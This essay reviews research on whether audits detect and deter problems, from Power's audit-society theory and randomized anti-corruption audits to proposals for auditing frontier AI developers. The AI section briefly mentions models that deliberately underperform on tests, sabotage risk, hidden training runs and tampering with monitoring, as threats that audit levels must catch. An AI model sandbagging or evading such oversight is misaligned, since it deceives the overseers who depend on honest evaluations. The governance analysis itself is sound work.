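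Reviewers work under the same pressures. Amyar, Hidayah and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the backstage of audit engagements*, observed teams at Indonesia's state audit body that had too few resources and poor plans. Team members and leaders coped by scaling down their procedures and playing down their own responsibility, and the leaders also supervised superficially. This is a case study of a single public body, but the pattern would be very damaging anywhere. The 51% in the earlier example depended on each person doing a reasonably good job. If time pressure lowers all three chances from 80% to 50%, the team will act on the problem only about one time in eight.

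None of these researchers measured a detection rate. Their work suggests that auditors' unease is often informative, but that budgets, awkward clients and weak supervision can stop them from acting on it. If so, the problem is more auditors' working conditions than their reliance on feelings. What they fear also matters, because an auditor who fears missing a fraud has reason to visit the warehouse, while one who mainly fears blame may be better protected by adding another signed form to the file.

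### Power's model of the audit trail

Many auditees complain bitterly about audits, yet they keep producing records for auditors, often more than anyone requires. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tries to explain why. His answer begins with the audit trail, the series of documents that lets someone trace a figure in the accounts back to the original receipt.

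An audit trail starts with what Power calls primary traces, which are simplified records in a standard form, such as a tick on a checklist or a score on a questionnaire. The organisation then adds these up into an account of its performance, which others may turn into a rating or a ranking. Power adds that making the records repeatedly changes the people who make them. They come to see the accounts as plain facts about their work, and they become inclined to make more records. A number can acquire this factual status, which he calls facticity, even if it is inaccurate.

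At first people resist the records as crude and contrary to what they value in their work, a reaction Power calls push. They also feel a pull, because they like seeing their work recognised in a form that others accept. Many academics think citation counts are a poor measure of research but still enjoy being cited. Power argues that push tends to weaken with repetition while pull grows stronger, and he describes the change in three stages.

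He illustrates them with a "stylized but not entirely fictional" university researcher. A chief executive emails her to say that her work helped him make important changes at his company. She is proud of the email but does nothing with it. Later her university has to report on the impact of its research outside academia.

1. *Compliance.* She thinks the whole exercise is misguided, since research benefits society in ways too indirect to report. But her dean strongly encourages her to write a case study, so she uses the email as evidence. People at this stage do what they must and criticise it openly, and some decouple the records from their work.
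2. *Routine.* The university now has a "chief impact officer", who helps her. Her case study gets the highest score, and the dean, who says he shares her doubts, receives a bonus. Colleagues start to call her "impactful" and ask for her advice. By this stage the records take up so much of people's time that rejecting them outright is costly, and critics turn to improving them.
3. *Amplification.* She and the colleagues she advises now go looking for such emails, and she collects and edits them so that they will stand up to inspection. Nobody has to make her do it. An email that was once a private pleasure has become a unit of performance.

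More records make the accounts seem more factual, which makes people more willing to keep them. This cycle also helps explain why criticism has so little effect. Critics usually attack a particular measure, and the natural response is to design a better one, which needs its own records. A university could drop its impact scores and still assume that any worthwhile achievement must leave evidence for an assessor.

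Power expects the change to be quicker under some conditions. Pilots rarely resist checklists, because pilots usually design them and a tick both guides the flight and leaves a record. People who rate restaurants and track their own health at home should find the same habits less strange at work. Fear of blame also speeds up the change. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and companies and their advisers documented internal controls far beyond what it required. The change is also quicker when the staff in charge of the records have influence, as a risk manager who reports to the board does. A diversity officer whose only records are attendance certificates from a half-day course probably lacks that influence. The process may never get past the first stage where people make records only occasionally.

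Auditors are subject to all this themselves, because they must document their own work for reviewers and regulators. The junior's initialled sheet is a primary trace. Power's model would predict that a firm worried about blame will produce thicker files, which don't necessarily mean that anyone has checked the stock more carefully.

The model is less pessimistic than *The Audit Society*. Power now says audit trails are not inherently harmful, because an ideal such as sustainability has little effect on an organisation until someone turns it into routines and records. Even the box-ticking that followed Sarbanes-Oxley eventually made internal controls visible to the public. Turning an ideal into records always risks distorting it, and he thinks people should weigh that risk against the benefit in each case.

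Power offers the model as theory and has not tested it, though he presents its propositions as testable. He remarks that it is hard to imagine a workplace with none of the conditions that speed up the process, and he counts this in the model's favour. But it makes the model harder to test, because a researcher would want such a workplace for comparison. He also concedes that people probably never stop thinking critically altogether. A researcher could follow employees from the day a new reporting rule arrives to see whether they complain less and volunteer more records as the years pass. Even if they did, some might have accepted the rule because the records proved useful, as checklists do for pilots, and the fiercest critics might have left.

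## The case that audits find and deter problems

Power asked why a society would spend so much on checking without first finding out whether it works. Many economists would answer that people are not easily fooled and pay for audits because audits are worth the money. Watts and Zimmerman (1983) gave an influential version of this argument in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*. They traced audits back to the fourteenth century, through merchant guilds, joint-stock companies and limited companies, and concluded that auditing had long been part of an efficient way to organise a business.

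### Why people buy audits that no law requires

Suppose a merchant sells shares in a voyage that should earn £1,000, and investors pay exactly what they expect to get back. They don't know him, so they assume he will pocket £200 and offer £800. If he pays £30 for an audit that convinces them he can take no more than £50, they will offer £950. An honest merchant gains £120 from the audit, while a dishonest one who had planned to take the full £200 loses £30. Honest merchants will therefore volunteer for audits, and investors will become suspicious of those who don't.

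In this story, nobody is naive and no government has to impose the audit, but investors must know roughly how well the audit works. If a £5 audit that checked nothing impressed them just as much, the merchant would buy that one, and auditors could stay in business for centuries by selling only comfort. Firms may also have hired auditors to get professional advice or head off stricter regulation. The long history of voluntary audits is good evidence that people valued them, but it doesn't show whether they were paying for detection.

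Some investors seem to have used audits for information. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, draws on work by the historian J. S. Toms to describe the cotton companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham. Many small investors owned the shares, and each had one vote regardless of how many shares they held. Amateur auditors chosen from the shareholders checked the accounts, local newspapers printed them, and investors relied on them heavily. By the end of the century, a few large shareholders had bought out the small ones, and they preferred financial controls and inside knowledge to audits. That audits mattered less to people who had other ways to get information suggests that the small shareholders had wanted information, not just reassurance.

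### What a list of scandals leaves out

Scandals show many of auditing's failures but almost none of its successes at deterrence. Historians write about the fraud at BCCI because the bank's auditors did not stop it in time. If a bank manager considers inventing a loan but drops the idea because an auditor will write to the borrower, there is nothing for a historian to find.

Comparing organisations that have audits with those that don't is not much better, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. The best solution is to let chance decide who gets an audit. Economists have studied audits assigned this way in Indonesia and Brazil, where governments were trying to stop local officials from stealing public money.

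### Village roads in Indonesia

In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were each about to build a road with money from a national development programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget, mostly to cover a dirt track with sand, rocks and gravel. Officials could steal some of the money by billing for more rock than they used, or by charging for the labour of villagers who had worked unpaid. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government's development audit agency.

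*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) raised the chance of an audit to 100% for 283 of the villages. Olken assigned audits at random to whole subdistricts, because officials who saw auditors in the next village might expect a visit too. The villages heard about the audit after they knew how much money they would get but before they started building. Village officials had little reason to fear prison, because prosecutions were rare. But the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting, where officials who stole might have to face their neighbours.

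To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, in the finished roads and measure the layers of material. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Builders always lose some sand and rock, so he built four short test roads with known quantities to measure normal losses. His measure of missing money was the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

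The share of spending on the road that was missing was almost a third lower in villages that expected an audit (19.2%) than in villages with the usual small chance of one (27.7%). Most of Olken's analyses put the difference at eight or nine percentage points, but one puts it at only 4.8, which could plausibly be due to chance.

Deterrence appears to explain the fall. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, when auditors had already visited some villages and others had only been warned. The effect was about the same in both groups. Officials also seem to have put more material and labour into the roads instead of just tidying their accounts, although the evidence for this is weaker.

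Anyone who read only the audit reports would have got a very different impression. The auditors found fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly with procedure. Half the villages had not kept the daily spending ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked receipts. The auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any. The prospect of the audit had already saved almost a third of what would otherwise have gone missing, even though the result looks like what Power complained about, with auditors fussing over paperwork while a fifth of the money disappears.

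Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. The auditors' marks for the road itself did not predict missing money, presumably because nobody can see from the surface how deep the rock goes. In Java, then, the records were a better guide to theft than an ordinary look at the road, even though Power is right that auditors often check records because they are easier to check than the work.

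Other results fit Power's theory better. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Relatives of village officials were about eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of households overall had such work. Olken suspects officials were replacing one way of profiting from the project with another, though he accepts that they may simply have wanted workers they could rely on.

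He also tried something closer to the local, public kind of checking that Power preferred. In some villages his team gave out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to explain their spending, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but on average missing spending hardly changed. Villagers who came to the meetings did stop some theft from wages, which took money directly from them, but they had less reason to contest missing gravel, which harmed everyone a little.

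The audits may have affected the villagers in a way the average doesn't show. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but not where there was one. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when they can leave it to credible auditors. Power made a similar claim about audits and curiosity, but he mainly worried about people relaxing because of audits that don't work, which is less reasonable than relying on good auditors.

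Olken estimates that each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, which made the programme worthwhile even on this narrow calculation. He cautions that the study covered only one round of audits, and that officials who meet the same auditors year after year may find it easier to bribe them.

### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Brazil's federal government has been auditing municipalities for long enough to give some idea of what happens after the first visit. In 2003 it set up a comptroller's office, which began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. By February 2015 the office had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, it sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two to examine a random selection of federally funded projects. They check the accounts, whether new buildings exist and are of decent quality, and whether residents are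 getting the services. The office then publishes the report online. Common problems include fake receipts, companies that exist only on paper, and unfinished buildings that a town has paid for.

The lottery picked some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared these with municipalities that were having their first audit at the same time. Because the selection was random, any systematic difference between the two groups should be an effect of the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. In places with local media, where mayors were likely to hear about audits elsewhere, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%.

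The economists estimate that the audits prevented about 567,000 reais of corruption a year in the average municipality, including the effect on neighbours. That municipality received some 15 million reais in federal money, and auditors had found that about 30% of the funds they examined had been diverted, so plenty of corruption remained.

The 8% reduction measures only what a past audit adds. Every mayor in the comparison knew that the lottery might pick his town next. Any honesty that fear produced affected both groups, so it doesn't show up in the difference between them. The full effect of the programme could be a good deal larger.

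Avis and colleagues also modelled why mayors changed their behaviour. They attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to the legal consequences of getting caught, and much less to voters removing corrupt mayors or to better candidates standing for office. Mayors had good reason to fear legal action, which was 20% more likely in municipalities that had been audited before.

Unlike the Indonesian study, this one measures corruption from the auditors' own reports, so a mayor who had learned from his first audit how to hide theft would look more honest in his second. The economists tested for this and found no evidence that it happened, but nobody independently measured what the auditors missed. The economists also found that audits did not reduce irregularities due to mismanagement. This limits the case for audits, because many of those Power criticised were supposed to make hospitals and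 schools run better, not just stop people from stealing.

Other experiments that Avis and colleagues describe suggest that timing matters. In 2009 the Brazilian office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The proportion of local purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. In Puerto Rico, audit reports that came out just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had faded by later rounds. Politicians there, unlike Brazilian mayors, could predict when the auditors would come.

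This evidence makes it very hard to maintain that audits in general are only for show. How far it counts against Power depends on how closely other audits resemble these. The auditors in Java and Brazil worked for the government, and the officials they checked had neither chosen nor paid them, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is important. They were also looking for stolen money, and they went to see what the funds had bought. An auditor checking how a university monitors its own teaching has a much vaguer task, and nobody has run a comparable experiment to test whether such audits help students learn more.

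### Who uncovers fraud

Researchers can't assign auditors to companies at random, so arguments about company audits often focus on who uncovers frauds. In ACFE's 2026 survey, tips uncovered 43% of frauds and external audits 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, found a similar pattern among much bigger frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed only about a tenth of them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators each revealed more, although none of them had the job of checking the accounts.

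External auditors found only 2% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, but internal auditors, who work for the organisation and examine other people's departments, found another 15%. The frauds that external auditors found also tended to be large, with a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for frauds uncovered by tips. This is probably because external auditors focus on material errors and arrive late, when a fraud has had time to grow.

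The share of frauds that auditors uncover also depends on how many others report first. Suppose 100 companies each have a fraud, and auditors, who come at the end of the year, can find half of any group of frauds. If employees report 60 during the year, the auditors find 20 of the remaining 40, or 25% of the 80 frauds that anyone discovers. They would also have found 30 of the 60 that employees reported, but those aren't credited to them. If employees report 90 instead, the auditors find five of the remaining ten, and their share drops to about 5%, even though their detection rate is still 50%.

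These figures also do not count the frauds that audits deterred. If audits deterred every fraud that auditors could find, the auditors' share of discoveries would be zero, so a low share does not prove that auditing is useless.

Defenders of auditing make the opposite mistake with the same surveys when they treat lower losses at audited organisations as a measure of how much audits reduce fraud. Among the victims in ACFE's 2026 data, the median loss was $100,000 at organisations with an external audit of their accounts, a third lower than the $150,000 at those without one. Frauds lasted 12 months at the audited organisations and 15 at the others. The same comparison of losses two years earlier, which McGowan and McNeal cited, gave 52%. Audits can hardly have become so much less effective in two years, so the cases that happened to be in each survey probably account for much of the change.

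Larger organisations are more likely to have both audits and other safeguards. Of the fraud victims with at least 100 employees, 91% had an external audit and 85% had a hotline for reporting fraud. Among smaller victims, the figures were 51% and 24%. ACFE looked at 18 safeguards, and victims that had any one of them lost less than victims that lacked it. The difference was 7% for whistleblower rewards and 55% for regular management review. Having a code of conduct went with a 50% smaller loss. If the safeguards caused these differences, a code that people may never have read would reduce losses more than an audit.

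These differences are misleading as measures of cause and effect. If each safeguard independently caused all of its reduction, multiplying the differences together would mean that an organisation with all 18 would lose about $180 to a fraud that would have cost an organisation with none $1 million. Evidently the safeguards tend to occur together, and in organisations that differ in other ways too. ACFE itself describes the safeguards as "associated with" lower losses, and such data cannot show more than an association.

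The survey also includes only organisations that had a fraud. If audits deterred petty thieves but not determined ones, audited organisations would have far fewer frauds, but their typical fraud would be larger, so audits would seem to make losses worse. A reliable estimate of deterrence needs data on organisations without fraud, and good reason to think that the audited and unaudited organisations were otherwise alike.

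### Power's critics and his replies

Maltby, an accounting scholar then at the University of York, wrote one of the most hostile responses to Power. She thinks he forgot the people who would benefit from audits that find problems. In his account of the expectations gap, auditors and regulators both gain. Maltby asks what happened to the investors who lost their savings, and to the employees and creditors who might have cut their losses if the auditors had warned them.

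She points out that charities, pressure groups and trade unions have repeatedly demanded environmental and social audits, and that companies have repeatedly resisted them. Companies would have little reason to resist if audits could only make them look good. Even an audit that a company pays for can embarrass it. In 1997, a leaked report that Ernst & Young had written for Nike disclosed lethal dangers to workers in Vietnam. Because the public learned of the report through a leak, it is better evidence that auditors can find problems than that they will tell outsiders about them.

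Power's own proposals partly answer this criticism, because he wanted audit reports that would give citizens something to argue about. He would also say that wanting good audits is not enough to get them, since most people can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. That reply is convincing for small investors, but less so for a trade union whose members work in the factory and know what the auditor should have found.

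Critics have also objected that Power never clearly defined "audit". He left the term vague deliberately, arguing that how people used the idea mattered more than what particular auditors did. Maltby replies that this lets Power count anything called an audit as evidence, and gives as examples a gym's audit of its customers' muscles and a school project in which children audit their packed lunches. Without a definition, nobody can measure whether the number of audits has grown.

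Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, are more sympathetic to Power, but they too question his definition of auditing, his account of why it spread, and his view of how it relates to performance measurement. The difference between auditing and measuring performance matters for one of Power's best examples, the research grades that changed what British academics published. Funding bodies could have awarded those grades without using auditors. If the grades did the damage, abolishing audits would not repair it, and a good audit might have exposed it. Power's later model of the audit trail accounts for this better because it gives the main role to records and scores rather than to auditors.

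Humphrey and Owen end by considering how auditing could play a more positive role than the one Power described. David Hatherly, a British accounting professor, made a related argument that audits can restore trust. Power had stressed that checking can express and spread distrust. But someone who has lost trust in a supplier may deal with it again after an independent check, and may stop asking for checks after several good reports. Whether an audit restores trust or spreads distrust is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether the audit could have found anything bad. Power's recent view of audit trails is milder, which moves him some way towards his critics.

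*In Search of the Audit Society* (2000), by Mary Bowerman, Helen Raby and Christopher Humphrey, examined auditing in British health care, policing and schools. It concluded that Britain had an audit "mess" instead of an audit society, with many kinds of checking and no single system behind them. This is evidence against the view that auditing has taken over public life according to one logic. It is weaker evidence against Power's claim that audits produce comfort, because a disorderly collection of weak checks can reassure people as well as an orderly one can. For example, patients may feel very safe in a hospital with five sets of inspectors if they don't know that each set relies on the other four.

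Maltby also finds Power's history too simple. Power treats company auditing as the model that later spread to the public sector, but England's Exchequer was already auditing royal officials in the twelfth century. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, auditors elected by ratepayers, auditors appointed by the government and professional accountants competed to check municipal accounts. A third of the old municipal corporations still did not use professional accountants when they were abolished in 1974. The expansion Power described in the 1980s was real, but he may have mistaken the growth of an old practice for a new one.

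Maltby is least fair about motives. Power's admirers include many academics and doctors, and she calls their complaints "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Some professionals no doubt resent having to explain themselves, but their resentment doesn't show whether an audit finds problems. A doctor may resent an audit because it threatens to expose her mistakes, or because it takes up her afternoon and would never expose anyone's.

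The most damaging criticism of Power is Maltby's accusation that he is averse to evidence. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues. They found no dramatic increase in the role of audit, and suggested that Power's thesis was "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the result the theory predicts. A researcher who studies only hospitals where audits did harm can learn a lot about how the harm came about, but not how often audits do harm or whether similar audits did some good in other hospitals.

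Power replied to his early critics in *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000), where he called for more empirical work. Three years later, in a passage that Maltby quotes, he wrote that researchers should concentrate on gathering evidence of negative consequences. Such evidence would help show what can go wrong, but concentrating on it repeats the mistake his critics complained of. A study that recorded only the harm done by surgery could not show whether patients should have operations.

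By 2024 Power was discussing three weaknesses that critics had identified in his work: his choice of cases, his focus on Britain, and the lack of an explanation for how auditing persists in organisations and changes over time. His answer, the model of the audit trail, suggests a mechanism and is not specific to Britain. It does much less to address the choice of cases, since a researcher could still choose to apply it only to organisations where record-keeping had already become excessive.

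Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, defended writing books like his because they help ideas travel between fields. His own book's ideas did travel, and people who had never thought about auditing began to ask what their auditors actually checked. To find out how often auditors check too little, researchers have to choose which audits to study before they know the results, as they did with the roads in Java. They also need their own measure of the problems so that they can count the ones the auditors missed.

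## The same dispute about AI companies

People who want to audit artificial intelligence have also used Power's ideas, sometimes in ways that would probably surprise him. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) accepts Power's claim that an auditor's main function is to produce comfort, and counts it in favour of auditing. He reasons that nobody can remove every risk from an AI system, but regular and open procedures can help people with competing interests trust one another. He also takes from Power the point that auditors must be independent of the auditee, yet audits work best when the two cooperate. Financial companies manage this tension by dividing the checking among managers, internal auditors and external auditors, and Mökander suggests that the same arrangement could reduce the risks of AI.

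In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) borrow Power's idea of making things auditable. Power worried about what this does to people's work, but Verma and colleagues want more of it because many AI developers keep poor records of their data and tests, and outsiders can check very little without those records.

Both borrowings leave out most of Power's criticism. Regular procedures justify trust only if they would have exposed a serious problem, and good records don't guarantee that anyone looks at the work behind them. Mökander recognizes this problem and warns that safety audits can become box-ticking that creates a false sense of security. He also notes that governments and AI companies both have an interest in promoting audits, which leaves academics to find out whether they work. So far, people have argued about AI audits mostly by analogy with other industries and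 have reached three very different conclusions.

### Rigorous outside audits can justify confidence

Brundage and colleagues are optimistic, provided the audits are good enough. Their plan covers frontier AI developers, which they define as companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. In what they call frontier AI auditing, outsiders rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. To do this, the auditors need deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish.

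They expect published information to become less adequate. A company may use its most dangerous model only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. It may withhold details of a risk so that criminals can't use them. Models are also becoming harder to understand from their answers alone, and some may deliberately underperform on tests. When a company publishes test results, outsiders often can't tell whether it softened or left out the bad ones.

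The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, people stealing or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company, because an auditor who judges one product correctly can still be badly wrong about the company that makes it.

No single audit could establish everything about such a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much confidence an audit can support and which mistakes or deceptions it could still miss.

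| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that only skilled probing brings out |
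| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training records; detailed safety documents; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training of models; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
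| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; computer hardware; sites and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This resembles the negative wording that accountants use for limited assurance, but it includes how long the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They count as one of the first examples a review in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

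Auditors at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. They could then report that the company had followed its own rules before releasing a particular model, though they would still be assuming that nobody there was actively deceiving them.

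AAL-3 auditors would drop most of that assumption. They would track how the company used its computing power to check whether it had trained any large model without telling them. AAL-4 is for readers who think the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control, and suggest that such audits might one day verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

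They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean companies that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

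The recommended minimum is therefore a level at which auditors cannot detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels in words and give no detection rates, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious safety problem, and half of these are hiding it while the other half don't know about it. If AAL-1 auditors find 60% of the unknown problems and none of the hidden ones, they find 30% of all problems. Assuming no false alarms, a clean report then lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to about 15%, and about 70% of the undetected problems are hidden ones. If AAL-3 auditors find 90% of the unknown problems and 70% of the hidden ones, a clean report lowers the chance to about 5%.

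Stating the level should help careful readers judge how much comfort to take from an audit. It may not help most people, who already misunderstand what ordinary company audits check. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent safety audit, and many customers would not ask at what level.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will tick boxes, that developers will shop around for favourable opinions, and that companies will learn to satisfy the tests without becoming safer. They want a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Power predicted such calls to audit the auditors, but the AALs do at least list what readers must still take on trust. Even at AAL-3, readers have to assume that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

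*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading the auditors' independence as well. It covers audits of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and audits that use such agents to do the checking. Each audit would get separate scores from 0 to 3 for the auditor's incentives, the components that auditor and auditee share, and how hard the evidence would be to fake. The lowest of the three scores would limit the overall grade. An auditor with no financial ties to a developer might still get a low grade for using that developer's model to do the checking, since the model could have the same blind spots as the system under audit.

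Several contributors to the Brundage plan work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. Still, some evidence supports their view. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These few successes show that outsiders can find problems, but not how many they miss.

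### Licensed private verifiers

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed giving private verifiers a more formal role. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023.

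In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl opposes both proposals but summarises how they would work. The government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license independent verification organisations to achieve them. Developers could choose whether to seek certification from a licensed verifier, and those certified would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. In Fathom's version they could not, so a verifier could seriously punish a developer only by giving up that developer's fees.

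The arrangement is attractive because officials would not need to know how to test an AI model. They would say what level of safety they wanted, and verifiers would compete to find better ways to measure it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes it would "insulate the facts" about AI from political fights over what to do about them.

Competition rewards good verifiers only if somebody can recognise them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* admits that the field still lacks shared rules on independence, standards for the work, accreditation, and clarity about who is liable when an approved system causes harm. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". If so, they will probably compare verifiers by price and speed. The protection from lawsuits makes this more worrying. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving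 developers a broad legal shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Audits will give false assurance

Scholl thinks bad verifiers would drive out good ones even if everybody could tell them apart. Developers want as little oversight as possible, so they will hire whichever verifier approves models fastest and most cheaply. A strict verifier loses clients now, while a lenient one may not be penalized for a decade. He sees a precedent in the credit rating agencies, which approved bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crash despite being certified by the government. He also mentions the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who faced a fine of just $745,000.

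Customers may not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire code because a fire would destroy their own property. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it. Scholl expects some customers to see a lenient verifier as an advantage, since it would let developers concentrate on the features those customers want.

Fathom could reply that verifiers would fear losing their licences. Suppose lenient tests bring a verifier an extra $2 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. If leniency raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by ten percentage points, the expected cost is $5 million, and the verifier should be strict. If the increase is only one point, the expected cost is $500,000, and leniency is more profitable. Revoking licences could therefore deter carelessness about common and visible failures,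 such as chatbots that give bad medical advice, but it would do much less about the rare disasters that worry Scholl more.

His argument is strongest against schemes in which developers pick from competing verifiers. He considers assigning verifiers at random, which would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, but objects that it would also remove the incentive to develop better tests. That is a real drawback for Fathom's scheme, but governments or charities could pay for research into better tests directly. An auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid would have much less reason to be lenient.

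Other critics worry more about the label "audited" than about competition. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that weak audits could give false assurance that a company was complying with laws and social norms. Audit washing means using such an audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system, much as greenwashing makes a polluting company look clean. A company can do this without lying, by hiring an auditor to answer an easy question and letting the public assume the auditor answered a harder one.

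*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, argues that an auditing standard can contribute to audit washing. If auditors can satisfy the standard without achieving what its writers intended, they can present a poor audit as one that follows recognised rules. The paper cites a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. Researchers found that an audit could meet the law's requirements without fully checking for bias. Such a standard can make matters worse, because people trust a weak audit more when it meets an official standard.

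Some evidence suggests that AI audits often change little. *AI auditing* (2024) reviewed work by academics, journalists, law firms, consultants and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. It found little clear impact from audits that consultants did for paying clients, apart from one firm's work that set a precedent for policy. This evidence is limited, because a consultant who privately persuades a client to fix a dangerous product may leave no more public trace than one who achieves nothing.

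Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, fear that established auditing firms will take over the auditing of algorithms. They studied British and European laws on large online platforms, not audits of AI developers. Researchers have spent years devising ambitious ways to test algorithms, and Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional auditors may reduce these to standard procedures, or lose them among subcontractors and tight deadlines. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar partnerships, in which big professional firms could hire AI specialists as subcontractors, but a lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit. Such partnerships are hard to avoid because few organisations have all the necessary skills. But a specialist's doubts may not reach the final report, just as a junior auditor's doubts may never reach the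 partner who signs.

Part of the difficulty is scientific. An article in The Independent on Power's argument called audits a "comforting illusion" that people can understand and manage things that may be beyond control. An auditor can count a company's stock, but Fathom admits that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure an AI system that is hard to see into and may answer the same question differently each time. Even an honest, well-paid auditor could therefore give false assurance by trusting a test that measures the wrong thing.

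### Checking should help developers improve

Some researchers care more about helping developers find and fix problems early than about certifying them to outsiders. One approach is internal audit, in which auditors report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, credit Jonas Schuett with one of the first arguments for internal audit at AI developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, already requires each company to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing the most serious risks properly.

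Internal auditors can see more than external auditors, and sooner. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, about three would appear between annual audits, while internal auditors could examine each one before its release. ACFE's fraud survey is also encouraging, since internal auditors discovered far more of the frauds than external auditors did.

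Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things that internal auditors could examine:

- *The model*, including whether it has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards withstand people who try to get round them.
- *The systems around the model*, such as the security that stops thieves from copying it and the monitoring that detects misuse.
- *Governance*, including who can approve a release, who can stop one, and whether warnings reach the board.

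Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and delays releases the most, and its results go out of date fastest. Auditing governance is cheap and causes little disruption, and its results stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues have a good reason to want all three kinds of audit, since even a very well-tested model is dangerous if someone steals it and removes the safeguards. But a company that wanted to avoid disruption would choose to audit governance alone. Its auditors would then be checking the committees that check the safety teams, which is the control of control that Power described.

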